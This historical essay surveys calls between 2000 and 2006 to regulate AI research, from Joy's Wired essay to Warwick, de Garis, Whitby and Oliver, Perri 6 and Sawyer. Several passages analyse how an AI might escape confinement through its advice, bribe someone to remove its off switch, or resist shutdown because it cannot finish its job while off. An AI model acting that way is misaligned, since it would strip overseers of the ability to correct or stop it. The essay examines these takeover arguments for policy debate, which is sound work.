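# Early Calls for Government Regulation of AI Research, 2000 to 2006, and What Became of Them

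## What the calls asked for and what AI could do in 2000

Between 2000 and 2006 a handful of technologists and scholars, and one member of the US Congress, argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day escape human control and that society ought to restrict or supervise research on it. The best known call was *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Some of the advocates wanted binding rules, and others wanted little more than a serious discussion.

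The machines that advocates of regulation worried about did not exist in 2000. No computer could talk sensibly on whatever subject a person chose, let alone outthink its makers, so the case for regulation rested on an argument about where the technology was heading. Advocates feared loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems that affect them. Most of the argument that this could happen dates from the 1960s.

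### The loss-of-control argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

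Without that proviso, Good's statement is more or less the loss-of-control argument. Good did not mean it as a warning, though. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. As Gizmodo pointed out, people who quote him usually leave out both that claim and the proviso.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already sketched how the explosion might start. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building one with the latent intelligence of a baby would be mostly a matter of money, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978. He also thought there should eventually be only one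 such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. This is an early proposal for international control of advanced AI, though he made it in passing and with a joke ("Oracles of the world unite!").

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into the debate. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had left open how anyone would keep the machine docile, and Vinge considered and rejected two answers. The first was to confine the machine and use only its advice. Vinge argued that a machine thinking a million times faster than its captors would, over years of its own time, come up with helpful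 advice that also happened to let it escape. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version.

The speed of the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence (an AI far better than any human at nearly all mental work) matters for policy. Writers on the subject call this rise the takeoff. A hard takeoff lasts days or months, and a soft one lasts years or decades. Vinge had a hard takeoff in mind. He asked what the world would look like a month or two, "or a day or two", after the first machine awoke, and answered that the human era would be over.

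The philosopher Nick Bostrom described several ways AI could improve, which need not all proceed at the same speed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he expected AIs to help build better AIs and noted that one AI could copy a skill from another without repeating the training. Even without better software, an AI running on hardware that doubled in speed every eighteen months would double its thinking speed just as often. Faster hardware alone would therefore produce a tenfold gain in about five years, which is a soft takeoff. When Joy asked the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis over dinner about humans merging with machines, Hillis went further, saying that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

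People who agree on the danger could still disagree about when to pass a law, depending on whether they expect a soft or a hard takeoff. Legislators can wait for trouble and then respond in a soft takeoff, but a hard one may leave no time to respond, so any rule has to be in force before the first sign of trouble.

### Forecasts from computing power

By 2000, forecasts based on the falling price of computing had made the old argument feel urgent. The most careful came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina because robot-vision programs did roughly the same job and he knew how much computing they needed. A retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes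 about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 million MIPS. On the price trends of the time, cheap machines would reach that figure in the 2020s.

Moravec checked the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and almost any result of the match would have fitted some plausible value of it.

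The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, some two hundred times Moravec's figure. He still expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing in about twenty years, as he explained in Edge's *The Singularity*. At one doubling a year, the rate Moravec reported for the late 1990s, computing power would grow two hundredfold in less than eight years, so even large disagreements about the brain changed the forecast date only modestly. Kurzweil settled on 2029 for human-level machine intelligence, a prediction that the publisher of *The Singularity is Nearer* traces to his books of 1999 and 2005.

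All of these are forecasts about hardware, and their weakest point was the step from hardware to intelligence. Kurzweil granted that whether the software would exist was more controversial. Vinge allowed that single neurons might compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the machines of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude too weak and the singularity might never come. The forecasters' record was not reassuring either. Good's predicted date of 1978 had passed unfulfilled. Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how his own estimates had changed. In 1974 he thought that a trillion operations a second would be enough and that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could get there in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he thought it would take ten trillion, and by the late 1990s a hundred trillion, which he expected in a personal computer by about 2030.

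A partial test came in 2005, when IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Bostrom noted in a postscript that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Moravec had said, however, that AI researchers would have to wait until such power was cheap, and Blue Gene/L was expensive. Bostrom later added that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below one half. He said his paper had set out the case for an early date without denying that there was a case against it.

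### AI at the turn of the century

AI in 2000 gave outsiders little reason for alarm. Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second, but its builders did not claim it was intelligent. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP had settled an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to resolve for sixty years. Consumers could buy dictation software, the Post Office sorted mail with programs that read handwriting, and experimental vehicles could follow roads, but commercial use did not go much further. Moravec, an optimist, wrote that half a century of development had barely brought computers to "insect mentality", and that many long-time AI researchers found it more believable that fully intelligent machines were a few centuries away. The field had stagnated for a long time in the 1970s and 1980s, and its veterans were wary of overpromising again. Few people were even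 trying to build a general intelligence, and as late as 2008 Bostrom reported only "somewhat more interest" in the goal than a few years before. Joy had designed microprocessors for years and had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine.

Regulation looked premature in 2000 because there was no dangerous product to license and no accident to investigate. No inspector could have said which laboratory was closest to building the kind of AI people were warning about, and no test could distinguish the early stages of a dangerous program from a good chess program. A rule written then would probably have covered either a great deal of harmless software or nothing at all. Advocates could reply that in a hard takeoff, evidence of danger would arrive too late to be useful. That reply is logically sound, but legislatures seldom act on an argument alone, so advocates looked for cases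 in which scientists or governments had acted early.

### The precedents

The favourite precedent was Asilomar. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from different species together (recombinant DNA), and some of them worried that they might turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues published a letter calling for a voluntary halt, which researchers everywhere observed. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the halt covered only two types of experiment: giving bacteria a resistance gene that their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry. Popular accounts often describe it as a moratorium on all recombinant DNA research.

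In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, over some outspoken dissent, that recombinant DNA research should continue under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to airlocks and showers on exit. They also assigned a level of biological containment, which at the higher levels meant using bacteria so weakened that hardly any would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed various laws in those years but passed none. The scientists regulated themselves, but the NIH funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold its money, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*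 explains.

Some biochemists had wanted a ban. One of them, Liebe Cavalieri, suggested that the Nobel Committee announce it would never give a prize in the field. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) retells the story in discussing AI. Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980, and hundreds of millions of experiments have since produced no documented hazard to public health.

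Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, doubted that the same method would work elsewhere. He thought it had worked because the researchers raised the alarm themselves, somewhat against their own interests, and settled the matter before a fixed opposition could form. He did not expect it to succeed in disputes involving strong commercial interests or conflicting moral convictions, and gave stem cells and modified crops as examples. Another reason AI fits the Asilomar pattern badly is that nobody in 2000 could list the worrying experiments for superintelligence. Scientists could list them for recombinant DNA in 1974 because the technique already existed and those experiments were the next ones planned.

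The other precedents came from arms control, and Joy relied heavily on them. After Hiroshima, the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that nations hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United States presented a version of this, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946. The UN never adopted it, and the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, so the precedent is mainly an example of how such plans fail. Biological weapons were a more encouraging precedent. The United States gave up developing them unilaterally and without preconditions, reasoning that they were hard to create but easy for others to copy, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

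Compliance would be hard to check. An atomic test releases radioactivity that other countries can measure, and in 1945 military nuclear work was reasonably separate from commercial work. Joy conceded that robotics, genetics and nanotechnology (engineering matter at the scale of molecules) do not divide this way, and that verification would have to reach into private companies on a scale nobody had tried.

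### Four different requests

People drew on these same precedents to ask for quite different things.

The most drastic request was to prohibit the research. Joy called this relinquishment, meaning deliberately giving up work judged too dangerous. Vinge had already argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. Bostrom likewise saw profits at every step towards human-level AI and no natural place to stop. He thought strong political opposition was conceivable once machines approached the human level, but doubted that people could agree on a ban and enforce it. Vinge's objection is a little too broad, since it would seem to apply to germ weapons as well, and the United States gave those up unilaterally. But germ weapons, unlike AI, had no expected consumer market.

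A government could also let the research continue but require developers to get a license and allow inspections. Gene splicing is now regulated in a similar way, with researchers required to register certain experiments and get a safety committee's approval. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed government regulation of AI in 2003. The difficulty, as before, is that the law has to say which programs it covers and the inspector has to know what to look for.

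Requests to fund studies are much easier to grant. In May 2003, U.S. Representatives Brad Sherman and Chris Bell asked that 5 percent of the research funds in a nanotechnology bill go to studying the technology's social and ethical implications, the same share as in the Human Genome Project, according to *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003). Such a provision doesn't stop any experiments, but its supporters can hope that the studies will show whether anything should be stopped.

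Finally, researchers could adopt voluntary guidelines. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit started by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, held a workshop in 1999 and announced guidelines for its own field the following June in *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000). A later version cited the NIH rules as an example of self-regulation and left open whether further controls would be necessary. The comparison somewhat overstates the strength of voluntary guidelines, because the NIH could cut off a laboratory's money and Foresight could not.

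One person can hold several of these positions at once, for instance by favouring study now and licences once machines come closer to human ability. "AI research should be regulated" might mean a bill in the present session of Congress, a bill in thirty years, or a conference. It therefore matters what each caller wanted done immediately. Callers often wanted milder measures than their reputations suggest, and several people whom later writers remember as demanding immediate regulation did not ask for it. Even Joy, despite his talk of relinquishment, described his "immediate hope" as taking part in a much larger discussion.

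## British warnings of a robot takeover and the reply from AI researchers, 1995 to 2001

The fear of losing control of machines reached British newspapers several years before Joy's essay, largely through Kevin Warwick, who was professor of cybernetics (the study of communication and control in people and machines) at the University of Reading. His group there built small wheeled robots that learned not to bump into walls. In September 1995 he told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that a computer matching some human thinking abilities would exist within fifty years, and that machines could begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century.

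Connor (1995) reported the talk for The Independent in *Machines 'could take over planet'*. Warwick's argument was fairly modest at this stage. He argued that no theory shows people cannot build something more intelligent than themselves, and that machines that matched human intelligence would then surpass it because of the advantages they already have. "We can't rely on intelligent robots being nice and generous", he said, since people are not nice or generous to less intelligent animals.

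In *Come in humans, your time is up*, an article marking the publication of his book *March of the Machines*, Warwick (1997) supplied the missing step from intelligence to power. He reasoned that many animals are stronger and faster than people, so intelligence must be what keeps people in charge, and anything more intelligent would take their place. He thought a baby born with a thousand times the normal brainpower would be no great threat, since people could kill it, but a network of machines would be harder to get rid of. He imagined a defence system that launches missiles without waiting for a human order. An intelligent version might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had one too. Its owners could not safely switch it off during a confrontation, and nobody could switch off the internet, because too many people depended on it.

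The article's best point is the one about switching off, which assumes only that people have come to rely on the machine, not that the machine is malicious. The rest is weaker than Warwick's 1995 claim that it would be crazy to call a takeover impossible. By 1997 he was telling readers to prepare for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets. It is reasonable to say that people cannot count on kindness from an unknown kind of mind, but it doesn't follow that they should expect cruelty. People farm animals because they like meat, and Warwick gave no reason why a machine would want anything comparable.

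His predicted dates also varied. Tech Monitor reported from a British Association talk that he expected robots as intelligent as humans within fifteen years, while in 1999 he told an interviewer it would take twenty to thirty years.

### What Warwick and de Garis wanted done

Warwick himself asked for a legal limit. According to the bookseller's description of his *March of the Machines*, he proposed an "urgent" anti-proliferation treaty, and the description of the revised edition, *In the Mind of the Machine*, repeats this. In *Futurist says we may be gone for our chips*, an Irish Times report of a talk in Cork, he tells the audience that "something has to be done to prevent disaster" and proposes the treaty. His sentence about the treaty matches the book's description almost word for word, so either he was reciting it or the reporter had the book to hand.

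Neither the descriptions nor the Cork report gives any terms for the treaty, such as which machines it would cover, who would sign it, or how anyone would check compliance. The name suggests the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of weapons to new countries and leaves existing arsenals in place. That would be an odd model for a danger that Warwick expected from the most advanced militaries. His 1997 article does not mention a treaty.

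He also seemed to have little faith in stopping the work. In April 1998 he introduced a brainstorming session at the Institute for Social Inventions in London. According to an account that Spudboy100 (2002) reposted to a mailing list, the race to develop AI was "very difficult to halt". The participants suggested giving the robots the Moon, training a team of agents to destroy hostile machines, and setting up zones free of computers.

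Warwick only just belongs with those who wanted immediate rules, because the remedy he actually worked on was upgrading people. In August 1998 he had an electronic capsule implanted in his arm, and for nine days it opened doors and turned on lights as he approached. In Salon's *Professor cyborg* he presents this as a first step towards connecting machine intelligence to the human brain, and calls the project "a race against time". He had already hinted at upgrading people in 1995. *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) reports that the physicist Stephen Hawking made a similar proposal in September 2001, telling the German magazine *Focus* that people should improve themselves by genetic engineering to stay ahead of computers.

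Hugo de Garis, an Australian who headed the Brain Builder Group at Utah State University, made a far more lurid forecast but asked for less. British critics usually grouped him with Warwick. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) used "artilect" for a machine trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than a person. He expected humanity to split between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who will kill to prevent it, and expected their war, late in the twenty-first century, to leave billions dead. When he asked lecture audiences to vote, he expected about a tenth to side with the Cosmists, but roughly half did.

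Some of de Garis's reasoning is more careful than his forecast. He built his circuits by "evolutionary engineering", in which a program generates many random variants, keeps those that perform best and varies them again. The engineer can watch what such a circuit does but cannot fully understand why. De Garis concluded that nobody could build reliable rules of conduct into a brain made this way. He also doubted that an off switch would help for long, because a clever machine could offer someone a cure for cancer in exchange for removing the switch.

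All the same, de Garis wrote, "It would be premature to stop the research on artificial brains now." He wanted public debate to begin at once, but would leave the decision on whether to proceed until machines threatened to become much smarter than people. This timetable depends on a soft takeoff, and de Garis expected decades to pass between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and their explosive growth. He thought the public and governments would need only five to ten years to react, but admitted that if the interval were just a few years, there would be no time for a debate. He predicted rather than proposed a global ban, which would follow "some nasty incident or series of incidents" and which the Cosmists would evade. He thought that stopping the research for good would take a police state able to search private homes.

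De Garis also acknowledged that he had a stake in the matter. One correspondent warned him that horror stories might lead people to demand a ban on his own field, as several nations had just banned cloning. De Garis called this good advice and said that he might tone things down if public opinion turned too negative. He described himself as publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist. He restated his case in a later paper, also called *The Artilect War*, and ended it by appealing to philosophers to take up the subject. He again did not ask for a law.

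### Whitby and Oliver on power and motive

The most thorough British answer was *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover* (2000), by Blay Whitby, who worked on AI at the University of Sussex, and his co-author Oliver. Whitby and Oliver said that people were already using the dangers of a robot takeover to argue for legally restricting or prohibiting AI research, and they wanted to prevent unwarranted limits. They did not say who these people were. Warwick's treaty fits the description, but de Garis's position, at least in the 2001 version of his book, does not.

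Whitby and Oliver began by distinguishing three possible meanings of "domination". Robots might rule people by force. People might slide into dependence because they prefer comfort to control, and hand over power more or less willingly. Or people and machines might change together until one could fairly say that the machines were in charge, though by then people might be so different that prediction is worthless. Whitby and Oliver also pointed out that machines might surpass people without taking over, and leave them alone.

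Whitby and Oliver concentrated on tyranny, because Warwick and de Garis had predicted it, and in a section called *The possibility of robot domination* they conceded that it could happen. Perri 6, a British social scientist whose surname is the numeral, had argued in 1999 that machines could not seize power without a vast knowledge of the world, good judgement and the ability to act together. To acquire these they would have to become "machine persons", full members of human society, and any power they gained would then look like the ordinary, legitimate kind. Whitby and Oliver agreed that the knowledge would be expensive to acquire but did not think it impossible. They also doubted that purely rational machines would be unable to cooperate. Experiments with programs that play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, suggested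 to them that some moral behaviour is simply rational and that engineers could program it.

In the section on *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, they made two arguments against Warwick. They argued first that intelligence does not bring power, because the cleverest people do not run human societies and never have. Second, even a machine able to dominate people would need a reason to do so. They suspected that writers who assumed such a motive were projecting human ambitions onto machines.

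The first part of the objection, that professors don't rule the country, is less damaging than it looks. Warwick was arguing from the gap between people and cattle, which is far larger than the gap between a professor and a prime minister. His comparison has a flaw too, since people also owe their position to language, hands and knowledge built up over generations. Andrew (1999) made a better objection in *In the Mind of the Machine*, a review of the revised edition of Warwick's book. He noted that Warwick mostly treats intelligence as the power to dominate, which makes his conclusion close to true by definition. Andrew added that the relevant contest would be between a breakaway group of machines and people working with loyal machines, rather than between a machine and a lone human brain. A takeover looks rather less likely on that comparison.

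The claim about motive is correct as far as it goes. Being good at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals a machine has, and nothing in a chess program makes it want to rule anyone. But Whitby and Oliver went further and said that Warwick cites no factor other than intelligence. In Andrew's reading of the book, the threat comes from machines that are given, or evolve, a goal of self-preservation, and Warwick's examples were cruise missiles and the networks that trade on the stock market. These machines have a job to do and few human checks on them. Even without wanting power for its own sake, a machine with almost any long job has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the job if it is off. The argument about motive also doesn't address De Garis's suggestion that a vastly superior machine might destroy people out of indifference, as people step on ants.

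Whitby and Oliver achieved their main aim of showing that a takeover is not inevitable, but they did not really show that it is improbable, as they also claimed. For that they relied on the number of plainly mistaken choices people would have to make first, and on their confidence that those in power had "the right stuff" to avoid them. Warwick's missile example is a problem for this argument, because two countries that automate their defences may each be choosing sensibly, given what the other is doing, and still end up with an outcome neither wanted.

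Whitby and Oliver's own advice was sensible and stopped well short of calling for laws. They proposed preventing a takeover the way one prevents a crime, by removing motive, means and opportunity. They said engineers should build in failsafes and program machines with ethical rules, and above all that people should keep the final say in decisions. They also said society should be wary of letting intelligent devices spread everywhere and should scrutinize any government order requiring citizens to use a particular technology. When someone at the original presentation objected that electric motors are everywhere and have not taken over, they answered in a note that motors cannot communicate with one another or change their function with new software. They wanted researchers to maintain high ethical standards and invite public scrutiny, and they congratulated Warwick and de Garis on starting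 a debate that now needed "a little more reason".

### The AI society's statement

The next reply was much angrier. The Royal Institution had chosen Warwick to give its Christmas Lectures for young people in 2000, which Channel 4 would broadcast. Britain's largest and oldest AI society, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour (SSAISB), objected in print. Colton (2000) wrote the reply, *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, for the society's committee. He called Warwick a "computologer", someone who uses computer science to tell the future as astrologers use astronomy. He put the mathematician Roger Penrose, who held that computers would never be intelligent, in the same class. He also wrote that Warwick's implant did nothing a badge could not have done. The committee did not want to silence Warwick, but it denied that he spoke for the field and said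 most AI researchers did not share his predictions. It offered no survey to support this, though Moravec's remarks about his sceptical colleagues suggest it was probably right.

The committee never said where Warwick's argument goes wrong. Colton did not discuss the step from intelligence to power, or how a superior machine would treat people. He left these out on principle, because the committee's policy was to "refrain from making predictions about the long-term future of AI" and get on with proving theorems, harmonising melodies and finding protein structures.

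The committee's policy of not making long-term predictions is understandable, since AI researchers had embarrassed themselves with forecasts before. But the committee did not quite keep to it. According to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000), members were considering a "robots won't rule" conference, and that claim is itself a long-term prediction. The policy also meant that the main professional body would not offer even a guess to a legislator who wanted to know whether rules might be needed in thirty years, although Warwick or de Garis would give an answer. De Garis had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same expertise, arguing that the people building the machines would see trouble first and had a duty to give warning. In 2009 the American AI society, AAAI, did set up a panel of researchers to work on long-term questions.

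Warwick answered that the lectures were "all about exciting kids and people about science", and did not defend his prediction either. Alan Winter, the Royal Institution's director of operations, said that the Institution had received 28 complaints, some of them remarkably similar, and that a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin". The committee had considered complaining to the advertising regulator that the Institution was billing Warwick as an AI expert, but decided against it. Both sides were arguing about publicity and said very little about whether machines could escape human control.

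### Perri 6 and the rules AI did need

Perri 6 returned to the subject in 2001 with two articles in which he took regulation more seriously than anyone else in the British debate. He still thought the takeover was a myth that Warwick had merely revived, and he now proposed a reason why it endures. He followed a tradition in sociology, going back to Émile Durkheim, which holds that people's fears reflect the categories by which their society keeps order, so that things falling between categories seem dangerous. A machine that makes its own decisions is neither quite a tool nor quite an agent, and Perri 6 (2001), in *Ethics, regulation and the new artificial intelligence, part II*, treats this blurring as a frequent source of the fear. He then tries to set out how autonomous a system has to be before the distinction blurs.

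That may well be why robot stories sell, but it has no bearing on whether the stories are true, since people can fear a real danger for bad reasons. Only 6's 1999 argument about machine persons bears on that question, and it is weaker than he thought. If machines gained power legitimately, as trusted managers and advisers, and people later found they could no longer correct or remove them, 6 would not call it a takeover, but people would still have lost control. This is close to the comfortable dependence that Whitby and Oliver described and then set aside for reasons of space.

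His practical proposals do not depend on any of this. In *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* (2001), he argued that the debate on the ethics of AI, which had faded in the late 1980s, should reopen because machines could now make socially significant decisions on their own. He said society had to settle which decisions to delegate to machines, and who is responsible and who pays when a machine decides badly. He used "regulation" broadly, for everything from consumer information to codes of professional ethics for designers to statutory controls. His summary lists these options but does not say which of them any particular system needs.

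This request differed from Warwick's because rules on delegated decisions could apply to software already in use. They would have required somebody to remain answerable for what a machine did, which is useful whether or not one believes in a takeover. They would not have stopped anyone from building a superintelligence, and Perri 6 saw no need for them to.

6's 1999 report, *Morals for Robots and Cyborgs*, published by the computer company Bull, came with a survey that asked the public who should do the monitoring. The Irish Times reported in *Study offers glimpse of robotic future* that 25 per cent of respondents put most trust in academics, and only 14 per cent would have trusted the computer industry to do it.

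## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research and its reception, 2000 to 2001

Joy's essay was about 11,000 words long and appeared in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, published in mid-March. Warwick had been making similar predictions about machines for five years, but Joy got a more respectful hearing because of his record. He had co-founded Sun, helped to write the Java programming language and co-chaired the US President's advisory committee on information technology. Security engineer Peter Trei's mailing-list post *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research* (2000) urged readers to take the essay seriously because Joy had "reputation capital to burn". The essay also drew attention because *Wired* had spent most of a decade promoting digital technology and was now publishing a warning of human extinction. The Globe and Mail's news story *Technology close to being out of control,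 respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) presented the essay as "a rare cry of caution" from the industry.

### The argument for giving up research

Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together, and counted AI as part of robotics. He thought their common danger was self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ can multiply, and so could a molecule-sized machine that builds copies of itself or a robot that builds robots. A small accident could keep growing long after the people responsible had noticed it.

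Joy thought individuals would be able to cause such an accident, because he expected the newer technologies to require little beyond knowledge and ordinary equipment. Nuclear weapons take scarce materials, large plants and closely guarded information, so only governments have built them. He called the new danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared a "terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Arms control relies on there being few parties to watch, each with territory and something to lose, so it would be little use against a disaffected individual.

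Joy based his argument about robots on the hardware forecasts. He expected that by 2030 machines would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for human-level intelligence. From there, he wrote, it was "only a small step to a robot species". He took from Moravec the observation that species seldom survive an encounter with a superior competitor. He also quoted a passage about people becoming so dependent on machines that they could not risk turning them off, which is much the same point Warwick made about the internet. He revealed only afterwards that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with mail bombs.

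Joy drew his lesson from the atomic scientists, who had started work because they feared a German bomb. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that reason, but the work continued, and the first test followed in July. Joy concluded that such projects gather momentum, so scientists have to decide before they succeed whether to stop. The history supports him on momentum, but it gives less support to his hope that scientists' consciences would do much to stop dangerous work, since the bomb project continued after the physicist Joseph Rotblat left it.

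Joy also considered defences, such as the shield that nanotechnologists had imagined, made of benign machines that would hunt down dangerous ones much as an immune system does. He thought that any shield strong enough to work would itself be dangerous, and that nobody could build it in time. In his view, the only realistic choice left was relinquishment, achieved "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

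### What relinquishment would require

To check that people had given up the dangerous research, Joy wanted a "verification regime similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale". Inspectors would need access to laboratories and to work done online, and companies would have to open up research that they normally keep secret. He suggested that new protections for intellectual property might make this bearable, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. Scientists and engineers would also adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered badly for it. The code is important to the plan because an inspector is unlikely to find a dangerous project that needs only ordinary equipment unless somebody inside reports it.

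Biological weapons control was an unlucky model for the broader system Joy proposed, because governments had not managed to set up inspections even for these weapons, which nearly everyone condemned. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections.

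He also left out most of what a legislator would need, such as a list of forbidden experiments, a body to decide on new cases, and penalties. Readers interpreted his plan in opposite ways. The columnist Tony Snow (2000) wrote in the Detroit News article *It's time to confront high-tech worries* that Joy wanted scientists to agree on a code forbidding dangerous ideas and that he "wants the government to enforce the moratorium". John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy's main remedy was for principled individuals to refuse to do the work. Their *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) called this weak compared with the threat. Snow was closer to what the plan would need, since only governments can run a verification regime, but Joy did address much of his moral appeal to scientists.

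Joy was equally vague about timing. He wrote that "the last chance to assert control" was rapidly approaching, but the steps he reported taking were raising the subject at two events of the Aspen Institute, a policy forum, and proposing that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up. In practice he was asking for immediate discussion and set no date for relinquishment.

Joy opened the essay with AI, and it explains his title, but his case for relinquishment fits the other two technologies better. A lone fanatic with a cheap laboratory could make dangerous germs, whereas on Moravec's figures only the largest computers would come near the power of a human brain for years. A superintelligent machine could also be dangerous without anyone misusing it. Joy's argument about individuals therefore adds little to the case for giving up AI research, and he borrowed his remedies from the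 control of weapons, which, unlike such a machine, cannot make plans of their own.

### Sawyer's brakes for AI alone

Two days after its news story, The Globe and Mail (2000) printed a response by the science-fiction writer Robert J. Sawyer. He treated the three technologies separately and wanted to slow down only AI. Thinking computers, he wrote, "pose a real threat to the continued survival of our species". He saw no reason why machines more intelligent than people would want to be slaves.

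Sawyer's request takes up two sentences. He reported Joy's view that "we can, and perhaps should, put on the brakes", and added, "I agree." He was unusually clear about which technology worried him, but he did not call for legislation or ask any government to act, and he mentioned no law, treaty, agency or date. The only regulator in the op-ed is a fictional one, the Turing organisation in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, whose job is to prevent AI from emerging.

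Sawyer's account of how AI might arise also suggests that it would be hard to prevent. He believed that intelligence emerges by itself once a system is complex enough. Anatomically modern humans, he wrote, lived for 60,000 years without art or religion, then acquired both with no apparent change in their brains. A machine mind might appear in the same way in something built for another purpose, such as the World Wide Web, he suggested. If he was right, stopping AI research would not prevent it. A government would have to restrict large computer networks, which Sawyer did not propose and almost nobody would have accepted in March 2000.

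Sawyer was more lenient with genetics and nanotechnology than with AI. He found it "unconscionable" to tell a boy with leukaemia that genetic research would stop, and he expected nanotechnology to end poverty. He argued that nanotechnology could not be kept from the masses because someone would need to smuggle only one microscopic machine out of the laboratory, which was exactly what Joy feared. Sawyer listed no comparable benefits for AI, though a machine that could outthink people could presumably help with leukaemia too. His distinction has to rest on the idea that a mind, unlike a tool, may not do what its owner wants. That is a respectable reason for treating AI separately, and Joy had not made much of it.

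Sawyer reposted the op-ed fifteen years later without revising it. A reader pointed out that he had since written a trilogy of novels about a benign machine mind. In *Bill Joy, 15 years on*, Sawyer (2015) replied that he still thought conscious AI "a potentially existential danger to humanity", though not necessarily one. He said the novels explored the possibility, "but by no means the certainty", that both sides win. His reply did not mention brakes and was milder than his 2000 description of conscious AI as "rightly to be avoided".

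### Whether a ban could hold

The angriest reply came from the philosopher Max More of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group whose members wanted to use technology to overcome human biological limits. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (7 May 2000), More called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised enormous medical, material and military benefits. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so they could hardly expect to stop research that is neither. He thought partial success would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".

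The nuclear comparison is less one-sided than More suggested. Eight countries had nuclear weapons in 2000, far fewer than could have built them, and most people would call that a partial success worth having. His argument is stronger for germs or replicating machines, because a single release may be enough to cause a disaster, so a treaty that most countries keep offers limited protection.

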